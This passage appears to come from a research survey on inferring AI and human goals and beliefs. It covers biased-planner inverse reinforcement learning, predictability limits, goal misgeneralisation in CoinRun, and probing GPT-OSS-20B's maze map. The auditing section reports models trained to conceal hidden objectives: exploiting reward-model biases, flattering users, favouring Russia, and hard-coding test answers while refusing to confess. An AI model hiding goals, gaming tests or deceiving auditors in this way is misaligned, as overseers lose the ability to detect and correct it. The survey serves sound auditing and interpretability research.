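These results don't contradict the theorems of Skalse and Abate, because the observer in each experiment had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Mistaking an investor for a borrower requires at least two unknown rewards that can be traded against each other. Skalse and Abate also object that the distance between two sets of numbers is a poor measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

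An observer who can't model a bias exactly may still benefit from modelling it roughly. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulations and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality greatly harmed inference, but that identifying the type of bias often helped a lot even when the assumed strength was wrong. An observer who knows that Alice is impatient may therefore not need to know the exact value of k.

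Imperfect models can also be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. However, a system can recommend a good route without knowing why drivers prefer it.

### Learning biases from data

An observer could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this with twelve simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. There were six types of planner (perfect, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), and each type also had a version that made random errors. The observer saw 8,000 examples of each person's behaviour and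 used a neural network to represent how that person planned.

In the first method, the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 of the mazes, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In the second method, the observer knew none of the rewards. It started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted that network and the inferred rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much real reward someone would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards perfectly.

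On average, learning the planner's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. Learning the bias from known rewards scored 89.5% of the maximum, and learning the bias and the rewards together scored 86.4%. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner scored 79.7%, and assuming a perfect planner scored 67.0%.

The table shows the results for the perfect planner and how often each method predicted the person's actions in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls.

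| Method | Reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning program | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Both learned, starting from a perfect planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Both learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted actions best was almost useless for finding out what the person wanted. It also collected 2.6% for each of the other eleven people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on whose actions it was given. The exact program was the worst at predicting actions, partly because several actions were often equally good.

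Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural one. Their results support this only for people who made no random errors. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the exact planner collected 8.7%, compared with about 91% for either of the main learning methods.

### Why a more flexible model is not a simple cure

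Each bias that an observer allows for is another way to explain an action without changing the goal. In the extreme case, the observer assumes a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are, but ordinary biases also make the goal harder to infer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers language models' preferences from a game where players decide how much to contribute. Its model allows for discounting, short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating earlier choices, and occasional lapses. A low contribution may then mean that the language model gives little weight to other players, plans only one step ahead, or discounts later benefits. The method reports a range of possible preferences, which depends partly on how likely the researchers thought each bias was beforehand. Evans and colleagues' result also depended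 on their prior assumptions, since the probability that the walker preferred the café rose above 0.59 when they assumed that large random errors were less likely.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that for one kind of fixed bias, a biased person behaves exactly as an unbiased person would in a suitably rescaled environment, so an observer can't distinguish the two cases by watching for longer.

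Because people have biases, an observer who ignores them can also infer the wrong goal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) allows for people who don't notice everything around them, and examines when an observer could detect this from their driving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task, whereas earlier methods assumed a fixed policy.

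It probably makes sense to add a bias when there is independent reason to expect it, and to restrict the possible goals at the same time. Allowing for temptation helped Evans and colleagues because they let the observer consider only a few things that Alice might want. If the observer had also considered that she might want to walk down a particular street, it could have inferred much less from her route about what she wanted for lunch.

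### What an observer can check

The most obvious check is how well a model predicts behaviour the observer didn't use to fit it. If Alice keeps passing the nearest doughnut shop and going into the next one, an observer who treats this as random error will make worse predictions than one who expects it. Bad predictions mean that the planner, the rewards or both are wrong. Good predictions are weaker evidence about the rewards, as Shah and colleagues' 72.4% result shows, and they can't distinguish the investor from the borrower.

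An observer can also try several models and see whether they imply the same goal. If Alice seems to prefer the café whether the observer assumes naive planning, sophisticated planning or a false belief, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these is right. Disagreement is a useful warning that the conclusion depends on the model, as in Orseau and colleagues' maze, where the inference reversed when they allowed the triangle to switch goals. But models can agree and still be wrong, because they may all share a mistake. For example, they will usually all assume that people tend to pursue what they want and not its opposite.

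Evidence about beliefs can rule out explanations that behaviour alone leaves open. If Alice read a sign for the nearest doughnut shop before going to a farther one, ignorance probably doesn't explain her choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly uses evidence about goals, learning how people behave in tasks where their rewards are already known. This works only if people plan in much the same way in other tasks. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different situations.

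Sometimes the observer can intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* proves that a period in which actions bring no reward can reveal confirmation bias, although such interventions can fail for fixed biases. The observer could ask Alice to order and pay for lunch before she leaves home. She will probably order doughnuts if she prefers them. If she is naive and prefers the café, she will probably order from there, because at that point it is worth 1.67 to her and the nearest doughnut only 1.33.

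## Predicting a system outside the conditions in which it was watched

An observer who knows a system's goals exactly may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its choice also depends on what it believes would happen there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict about a system's behaviour in new conditions from watching it in the original environment. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the observer knows the system's utility function and has seen the results of every possible decision in the original environment. They also assume that the system always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, which is accurate for that environment.

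### A second drug

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It gets a utility of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and is naturally at a certain level in 40% of patients. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at that level.

The table shows two world models that the AI might have. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which the AI cannot tell apart. Each pair of results shows whether a patient recovers on treatment A and on treatment B.

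| Patient type | Naturally at that level | No second drug: A / B | Second drug, model 1: A / B | Second drug, model 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | No | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | No | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | No | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Expected utility | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

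Without the second drug, the two models agree about every patient. The AI prescribes B with either model, so no amount of watching could show which one it has. With the second drug, an AI with model 1 would still prescribe B, but an AI with model 2 would switch to A.

The models have to agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already at the level the drug would produce. They can disagree about the other three types because nobody has seen those patients with that blood pressure. The AI may well know what the second drug would do to them, but the observer can't tell from its behaviour what it believes.

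### What the observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call a system **grounded** in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

Here V stands for all the variables, such as blood pressure and recovery. P_d is their real distribution after decision d, and P̂_d is their distribution in the system's model.

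A system is **weakly predictable** in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it would be worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the evidence. It is **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When there are only two possible decisions, ruling out one makes the system both weakly and strongly predictable.

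To check whether the observer can rule out treatment A, we compare the worst case for B with the best case for A. Types 1 and 4 recover on B, so B has an expected utility of 0.4 if no other type does. Only type 4 is sure to recover on A, but A has an expected utility of 0.8 if types 2, 3 and 5 also recover. B's advantage over A could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the opposite case, A has an expected utility of 0.2 and B has 1, so A's advantage over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

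The observer therefore can't rule out either A or B as the better treatment in the AI's view. The AI's behaviour still provides some information, since without it both limits would be −1.

Their first theorem generalises this calculation. Suppose that an intervention sets some variables Z to the values z, and the AI makes its decision in a context c. For each decision d, let p_d be the probability that Z would have had the values z anyway, q_d the probability of those values together with the context c, and m_d the average utility Y when both occur. The lowest and highest expected utilities that d could have in the AI's view are

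low(d) = m_d × q_d / (q_d + 1 − p_d)

high(d) = (m_d × q_d + 1 − p_d) / (q_d + 1 − p_d)

The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if low(d) is greater than high(d*) for some other decision d. The term 1 − p_d is the share of cases in which Z would not naturally have had the values z. The formula for low counts all these untested cases as failures, and the formula for high counts them all as successes.

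In the medical example there is no context, and the condition for ruling out A becomes

P_B(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_A(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1

The left side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is 0.4 below the threshold of 1. If more than two-thirds of patients naturally had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and recovered at the same rates as types 1 and 4 do together, the sum would be above 1 and the observer could be sure that the AI would prescribe B. Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

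### Weaker assumptions, fairness and harm

Real systems are unlikely to meet such strict assumptions, so Bellot and colleagues also calculated the limits under weaker ones.

| Assumption | Lowest advantage of B over A | Lowest advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
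| The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure indicates health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No second drug, but older patients, 90% of whom have that blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |

The true limits in the last two rows may be less extreme. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer doesn't know what, the AI's earlier behaviour doesn't help the observer and both limits are −1. Watching the AI in several environments or knowing more about what causes what can narrow the range. If the AI notices only large differences in utility, the observer needs a correspondingly larger gap before ruling anything out.

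Bellot and colleagues also asked what an observer can learn about an AI's beliefs about fairness and harm. Suppose a treatment cures 70% of women. By one standard, it is fair if it would have cured as many of the same women had they been men. Nobody can observe that, so the AI might believe anything from 0% to 100%, and the difference from the real figure could be anything from −70 to 30 percentage points. This range always includes zero, so behaviour can never prove that the AI believes its decisions are unfair. The range is also always 100 percentage points wide, so behaviour can't prove that the AI believes they are even roughly fair.

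An observer can learn a little more about harm, which here means giving a patient a treatment that fails when the alternative would have worked. Without the second drug, A cures 40% of patients, so B harms between 0% and 40% of all patients. An AI that knows the recovery rates must believe that the figure is in that range.

### Recovering a world model from competent behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at pursuing many different goals, anyone with access to its policy can recover an accurate model of its environment.

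The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The environment's transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must accept goals as instructions and follow a deterministic policy for each one. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

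If P is the real probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.75, we can estimate it to within about 0.06 using a perfect agent with goals up to depth 101. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate gives about the same accuracy if it does so for goals up to depth 10,001.

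The proof uses the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose the mouse on the icy floor can follow instructions, and its steps go where it intends 75% of the time. The experimenter asks it to try the same step from the same square 20 times. It can aim for at most r successful steps or for more than r, and its first move shows which it has chosen. When r is 14, a perfect mouse aims for more than 14, because that has a probability of 0.62. When r is 15, it switches to aiming for at most 15, because that has a probability of 0.59. From this switch, the experimenter can work out that a step succeeds between about 72% and 77% of the time, without watching the mouse take any of the 20 steps.

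This doesn't work for an agent that pursues only goals it must reach in the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still contain no information about the probabilities. However, their method worked better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. They trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to pursue deeper goals.

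### Why the two results are compatible

Richens and colleagues recover how an environment responds to the agent's own actions. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI and the observer both already know this, and ask what the AI believes would happen if something else changed the environment. An accurate model of treatments A and B isn't enough to predict what the second drug would do. If the AI could prescribe that drug itself, and competently pursued many goals that involved prescribing it, an observer could recover the drug's effects from its policy too.

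Richens and colleagues consider an environment whose state has two parts, X and Y. To plan for any goal, an agent only needs to know how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. It doesn't need to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X until someone sets X from outside. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

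The method also needs an agent that accepts instructions, so it cannot be used on a wild animal. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it takes the goals as known and infers the environment. It needs several goals to identify an environment, just as inverse reinforcement learning needs several environments to identify rewards. Neither method solves the umbrella problem, in which the observer does not know what the person wants or believes.

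The theorem also doesn't show that an agent plans with the model that an experimenter recovers. The policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues make no claim about how the agent uses it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. The extension covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. After its first move, such an agent can do no better on the test goals than wander at random, so it needs knowledge only to choose between the goals. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

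Real agents are also good at some tasks and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, therefore test an agent's competence separately for each transition between states. In a maze with 625 squares, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions where it had passed the test. When they put a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. But the test requires the real probability of each transition, or a good estimate, so it is better for checking what an agent knows than for learning about an unfamiliar environment.

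Lu and colleagues also proved that when an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy performs well. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent could then attribute this false model to it, when the agent might actually have an accurate model and plan badly.

### Two goals that come apart when a coin moves

In most of these results, the observer knows the goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a case where the observer does not. An AI trained to answer questions about the weather might learn either to report its own best estimate or to say whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the evaluators are right. But suppose a wind gauge jams at zero and the evaluators don't notice. An AI with the first goal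 could work out from other measurements that it is windy, while an AI with the second would say there is no wind. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an AI with the first goal, even if all the feedback is correct.

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent with the goal of getting the coin would behave the same way as one with the goal of reaching the end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

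**Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices can distinguish it from simple incompetence by scoring how well each description fits the behaviour, with lower scores indicating a better fit. In a gridworld, a path to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so the system still counted as an agent. A policy that got stuck after its starting position changed scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which slightly favoured a device.

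Success rates alone could have been misleading about whether the agent wanted the coin, since an agent will sometimes run into the coin without seeking it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent that simply moved right got it in 55.5%.

Moving the coin did not show what the agent was pursuing instead. Its goal might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, or just to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it carried on to the right all 114 times that it got there. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, so it seemed to have learned a different goal from the part that chose the actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as an example, but describes the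 agent as going to the coin's original location, which doesn't quite fit the wall test.

Another possible explanation is that the agent wanted the coin but believed it was always further to the right. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent may never have learned to notice coins, and saying it "ignored the coin" makes its behaviour sound more deliberate than it was.

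*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses CoinRun to illustrate a test of intention. If an agent heads for the end of the level to get the coin, it should stop heading there once the coin is guaranteed. The standard agent kept going even when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more often if just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to follow them anywhere. But researchers can only add the right variety to training if they know which goals they need to distinguish.

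It is hard to guess in advance which feature a system will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour for agents they trained to find coloured shapes in mazes.

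Brown and Young tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that the agents had never seen. They gave each object a score for each agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Some agents had learned to pursue one object and later another, and features of the earlier object often still attracted them after the later training. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted preferences from an agent's training history, which suggests that an observer who knows that history can predict some choices that could not be predicted from behaviour during training alone.

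## What evidence from inside a system adds

If we could read the beliefs of a person carrying an umbrella, we would know whether they wanted shade or expected rain. Nobody can do that with people, but researchers can record every number inside a language model while it chooses an action. It is less clear whether they can tell from those numbers what the model believes, let alone what it wants.

### A map decoded from a language model

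Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model mazes written as text, with one symbol for each square, and told it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open to densely walled. The model saw the whole maze at every step, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest.

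A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They then trained a **probe**, a small separate network, to predict from these activations whether a given square contained a wall, open floor, the model itself or the goal. Applying the probe to every square produces a map.

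The map was right for about 70% of squares overall, and for 75.7% in mazes 11 squares wide. In those 11-square mazes, a simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations was right for 39%, so the model seems to store the layout in a more complicated form. The better probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even in the largest mazes, the square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the real one.

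Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Over the same period, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%. They suggest that reasoning makes the model's activations carry less information about its surroundings and more about its next move.

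Longer plans were much harder to decode. The decoder identified all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be correct in 0.1% of cases, but that rate is easy to beat. Routes through a maze often run straight, so a decoder that detected the first direction and repeated it would also do better than guessing.

### Mistakes that fit the map

Suppose the goal is to the right and the model moves left. It may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be trying but be wrong about where the goal is. If the decoded map shows the goal on the left, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

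On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. This share was 88% in mazes with few walls and 37% in the densest ones. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations of the maze, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial fraction of the model's failures.

There are two reasons to discount this figure. On open floor, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some mistaken moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The inaccuracy may also come from the probe. Arghal and colleagues trained it to reproduce the real maze, so when its output didn't match the maze, they had no independent way to tell whether the model had a false belief or the probe had misread a true one.

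The figures suggest that misreading was common. In the smallest mazes, roughly 9% of all moves were optimal only in the real maze and 1% only on the decoded map, so the model apparently had more accurate information about the maze than the map showed. In the largest mazes, the two shares were about equal, at 13% each. Averaged over all sizes, 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the real maze explained the model's moves slightly better than the map did.

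Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing a single square for the goal ignores the probe's uncertainty. When they considered several likely positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. This result helps somewhat, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to be optimal for at least one of them.

The map is also evidence about beliefs more than about goals, since a model trying to avoid the square marked G would still need to know where that square was. Arghal and colleagues had to assume that the model was trying to reach G to judge which moves were mistakes. This assumption is reasonable because they had told the model to reach G, but it comes from the instructions and the behaviour, not from the activations.

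Even with those instructions, the model often picked up a useless key. In one set of mazes with two equally short routes, only one of which had the key on it, the model picked it up 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt for these mazes also explained how keys open doors and stressed the need to pick them up first, so the model may have been following instructions that no longer applied.

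### Information that is present but perhaps not used

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Similarly, an engineer could estimate the temperature of a room by touching the thermostat's plastic cover, but cooling the cover would not turn on the heat if the sensor was somewhere else. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) draws this distinction for models that look for malicious employees: a feature may be more active on days with incidents, but changing it may not change the model's predictions.

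Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses some information. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small mazes that differed only in the position of the model or the goal and called for different moves. They ran GPT-OSS-20B on both mazes and copied activations from one run into the other, a method called **activation patching**. If the model used the copied activations to locate the goal, its move should have changed.

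Copying activations from one maze to another at a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, even at the points where the probes had decoded the map. Copying all the layers at once changed the move, but only at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of one maze is almost the same as showing the model the other maze, so this result provides little evidence about the decoded map.

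The failed edits don't prove that the map is irrelevant. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers, in which case the layers they left alone could have made up for the one they changed. But until someone finds an edit that moves the goal on the map and changes the model's route to match, "it went left because it believed the goal was on the left" is only a hypothesis that fits the data.

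GPT-OSS-20B is also small by 2026 standards. Arghal and colleagues ran it on its low reasoning setting because otherwise it failed to finish reasoning about the large, dense mazes. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes might have different causes.

### Searching for a planted goal

An interpretation of a system is hard to check when nobody knows the system's real goal. One way round this is to train a model to have a particular goal and see whether people who haven't been told the goal can find it.

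Marks and colleagues organised an audit of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four human teams with different access to the model investigated it, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Three found the hidden objective. The audit shows that people can uncover a goal that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to show how much looking inside helped, since teams also differ in skill and luck.

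In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, which they could run thousands of times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. The auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued.

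Tools that read or altered activations helped the auditor with some models. They worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind of training, the auditor did nearly 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

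One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The table shows how often the auditor discovered this in 16 attempts.

| Tool | Evidence | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Behaviour | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label | Internal | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | Internal | 14 |
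| Many automatically written openings for the model to continue | Behaviour | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder helped by finding features related to AI governance, which gave the auditor the idea of asking about AI policy. The auditor still had to confirm the behaviour by talking to the model. In another case, the autoencoder found features related to the test cases in programming problems. The model's hidden behaviour was to write code that merely reproduced the expected answers to such tests, but the auditor didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

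Behavioural tools can do well simply because the right question gets a model to reveal how it works. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, therefore controlled what their models would reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of ten facts. Each model's rule used between one and four of these facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, others learned a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI observer saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

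Asking for explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, tools that calculated how sensitive the decision was to each fact improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. They mostly picked up which facts were on the list and their values. As with the map of the maze, the difficulty is that a model represents these whether or not its rule uses them.

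### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted goals may not be a fair test of tools that examine a model's internals, because a tool's success may depend on how carefully the researchers planted the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models with planted quirks. One simple tool for reading activations tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept their general abilities through the training.

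Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that no one had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, the language model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a line of code that picks a random number. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

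Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and had an AI predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's output attributed the behaviour to that part of the prompt for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

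The same kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. If many of the activations relate to Russian foreign policy while the model answers a question about gardening, an auditor has an obvious clue. Ordinary mistakes usually come from something in the prompt, which the predictor can already see.

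The predictor could only read activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that internal evidence is useless. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone could have answered their questions by changing the prompt and running the model again. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such experiment is available, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. But in those cases nobody can check whether the tool is right.

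### Whether a goal has to be somewhere inside

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers should expect to find goals inside systems. They point out that two systems can pursue cheese by entirely different mechanisms, and that one system may have several such mechanisms. A probe that recognises the pursuit of cheese in one mouse might therefore fail on another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general detector of goals, but less so for Arghal and colleagues, who trained and used their probes on a single model.

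A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. An astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows that they are the same planet, and examining her brain would not reveal that they are. A mouse may likewise be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. An observer has to know about the maze as well as the mouse to describe its goal as cheese. But internal evidence could show that the mouse responds to the colour, which would help to predict what it will do if it finds yellow soap in the maze.

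Rajcic and Søgaard add that a system might not represent its goal at all. They cite an experiment by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which cells in the brains of mice tracked the animals' progress towards a goal. Someone looking for a brain state that stood for the goal itself might have found nothing, even though the mice's behaviour was well organised around reaching it. This is a good reason not to assume what form a goal will take inside a system, but it is still worth looking, because El-Gaby and colleagues learned how the mice did it by recording from their brains.

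Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks to sort points into two groups, using two versions of the task with differently distributed points. They then tested whether a second classifier could identify which version a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that systems don't directly encode their goals, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable from the inside.

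The experiment can't support a conclusion that broad. The networks sorted points and took no actions, so each one's "goal" was just the task it had trained on. If a network trained on one version could also do the other, there might have been no difference to find. The classifiers also took only weights as input, whereas the probes in the maze study used activations, which show how a network responds to a particular input. Weights are hard to compare across networks. In a network with two linear layers, for example, doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second leaves all the outputs unchanged.

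Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers could be at fault, although they think there is a deeper reason. Either way, the experiment shows that it can be hard to recover even a simple training task from the raw weights of many separately trained networks, so a detector trained on some systems may not work on others.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Even if researchers could decode GPT-OSS-20B's map perfectly, and editing the map changed the model's route, calling the map a belief about the maze would still be an assumption. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it, and they set out exactly what conditions such an interpretation must satisfy.

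As in the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, the observer knows how the machine works and assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal state m. Here, though, a belief gives a probability to each of the hidden conditions that the world might be in. The observer also proposes a reward function and a model of how actions change these conditions and how the conditions produce sensor readings. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine moves from m to m′ after a reading i that the belief allows,

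ψ(m′) = the result of updating ψ(m) by Bayes' rule on the action and the reading i

action in state m = the best action for the belief ψ(m)

One of their examples is a machine whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. From a state of 0.5, it moves to 0.648 after one reading and to 0.12 after the other.

These numbers look arbitrary until an observer interprets the state as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden conditions. In the observer's model, if that probability is 0.5 and the machine takes action 2, the first condition then has a probability of 0.45. It produces the first reading 90% of the time, while the second condition does so 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability after the first reading should be

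0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

which is exactly where the machine goes. The same calculation gives 0.12 for the other reading, and the machine's actions are the best ones for a particular set of rewards.

An observer can't assign beliefs to this machine arbitrarily. If they kept the model but took the state 0.5 to mean a probability of 0.9, the updates would no longer follow Bayes' rule. Two states that lead to different actions also can't have the same belief, because the best action depends only on the belief. This rules out the trivial interpretation that fits a doorstop, in which the belief never changes.

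Knowing everything about a machine's internal states can rule out many interpretations, but more than one can still be consistent. The machine never receives the rewards, so doubling them all gives another interpretation with the same beliefs and actions. The hidden conditions also don't have to exist. If somebody generated the machine's readings by tossing a coin, it would go on updating in the same way, and the interpretation would still be consistent, although the beliefs would be about nothing real. According to Biehl and Virgo, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the world.

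Biehl and Virgo's conditions are too strict for most real systems because they require exact Bayesian updating and optimal actions. GPT-OSS-20B would almost certainly fail them because its map is imprecise and it makes mistaken moves. A looser version could still be useful for checking a probe. For example, if the model moves one square to the right, the next decoded map should show it one square further right.

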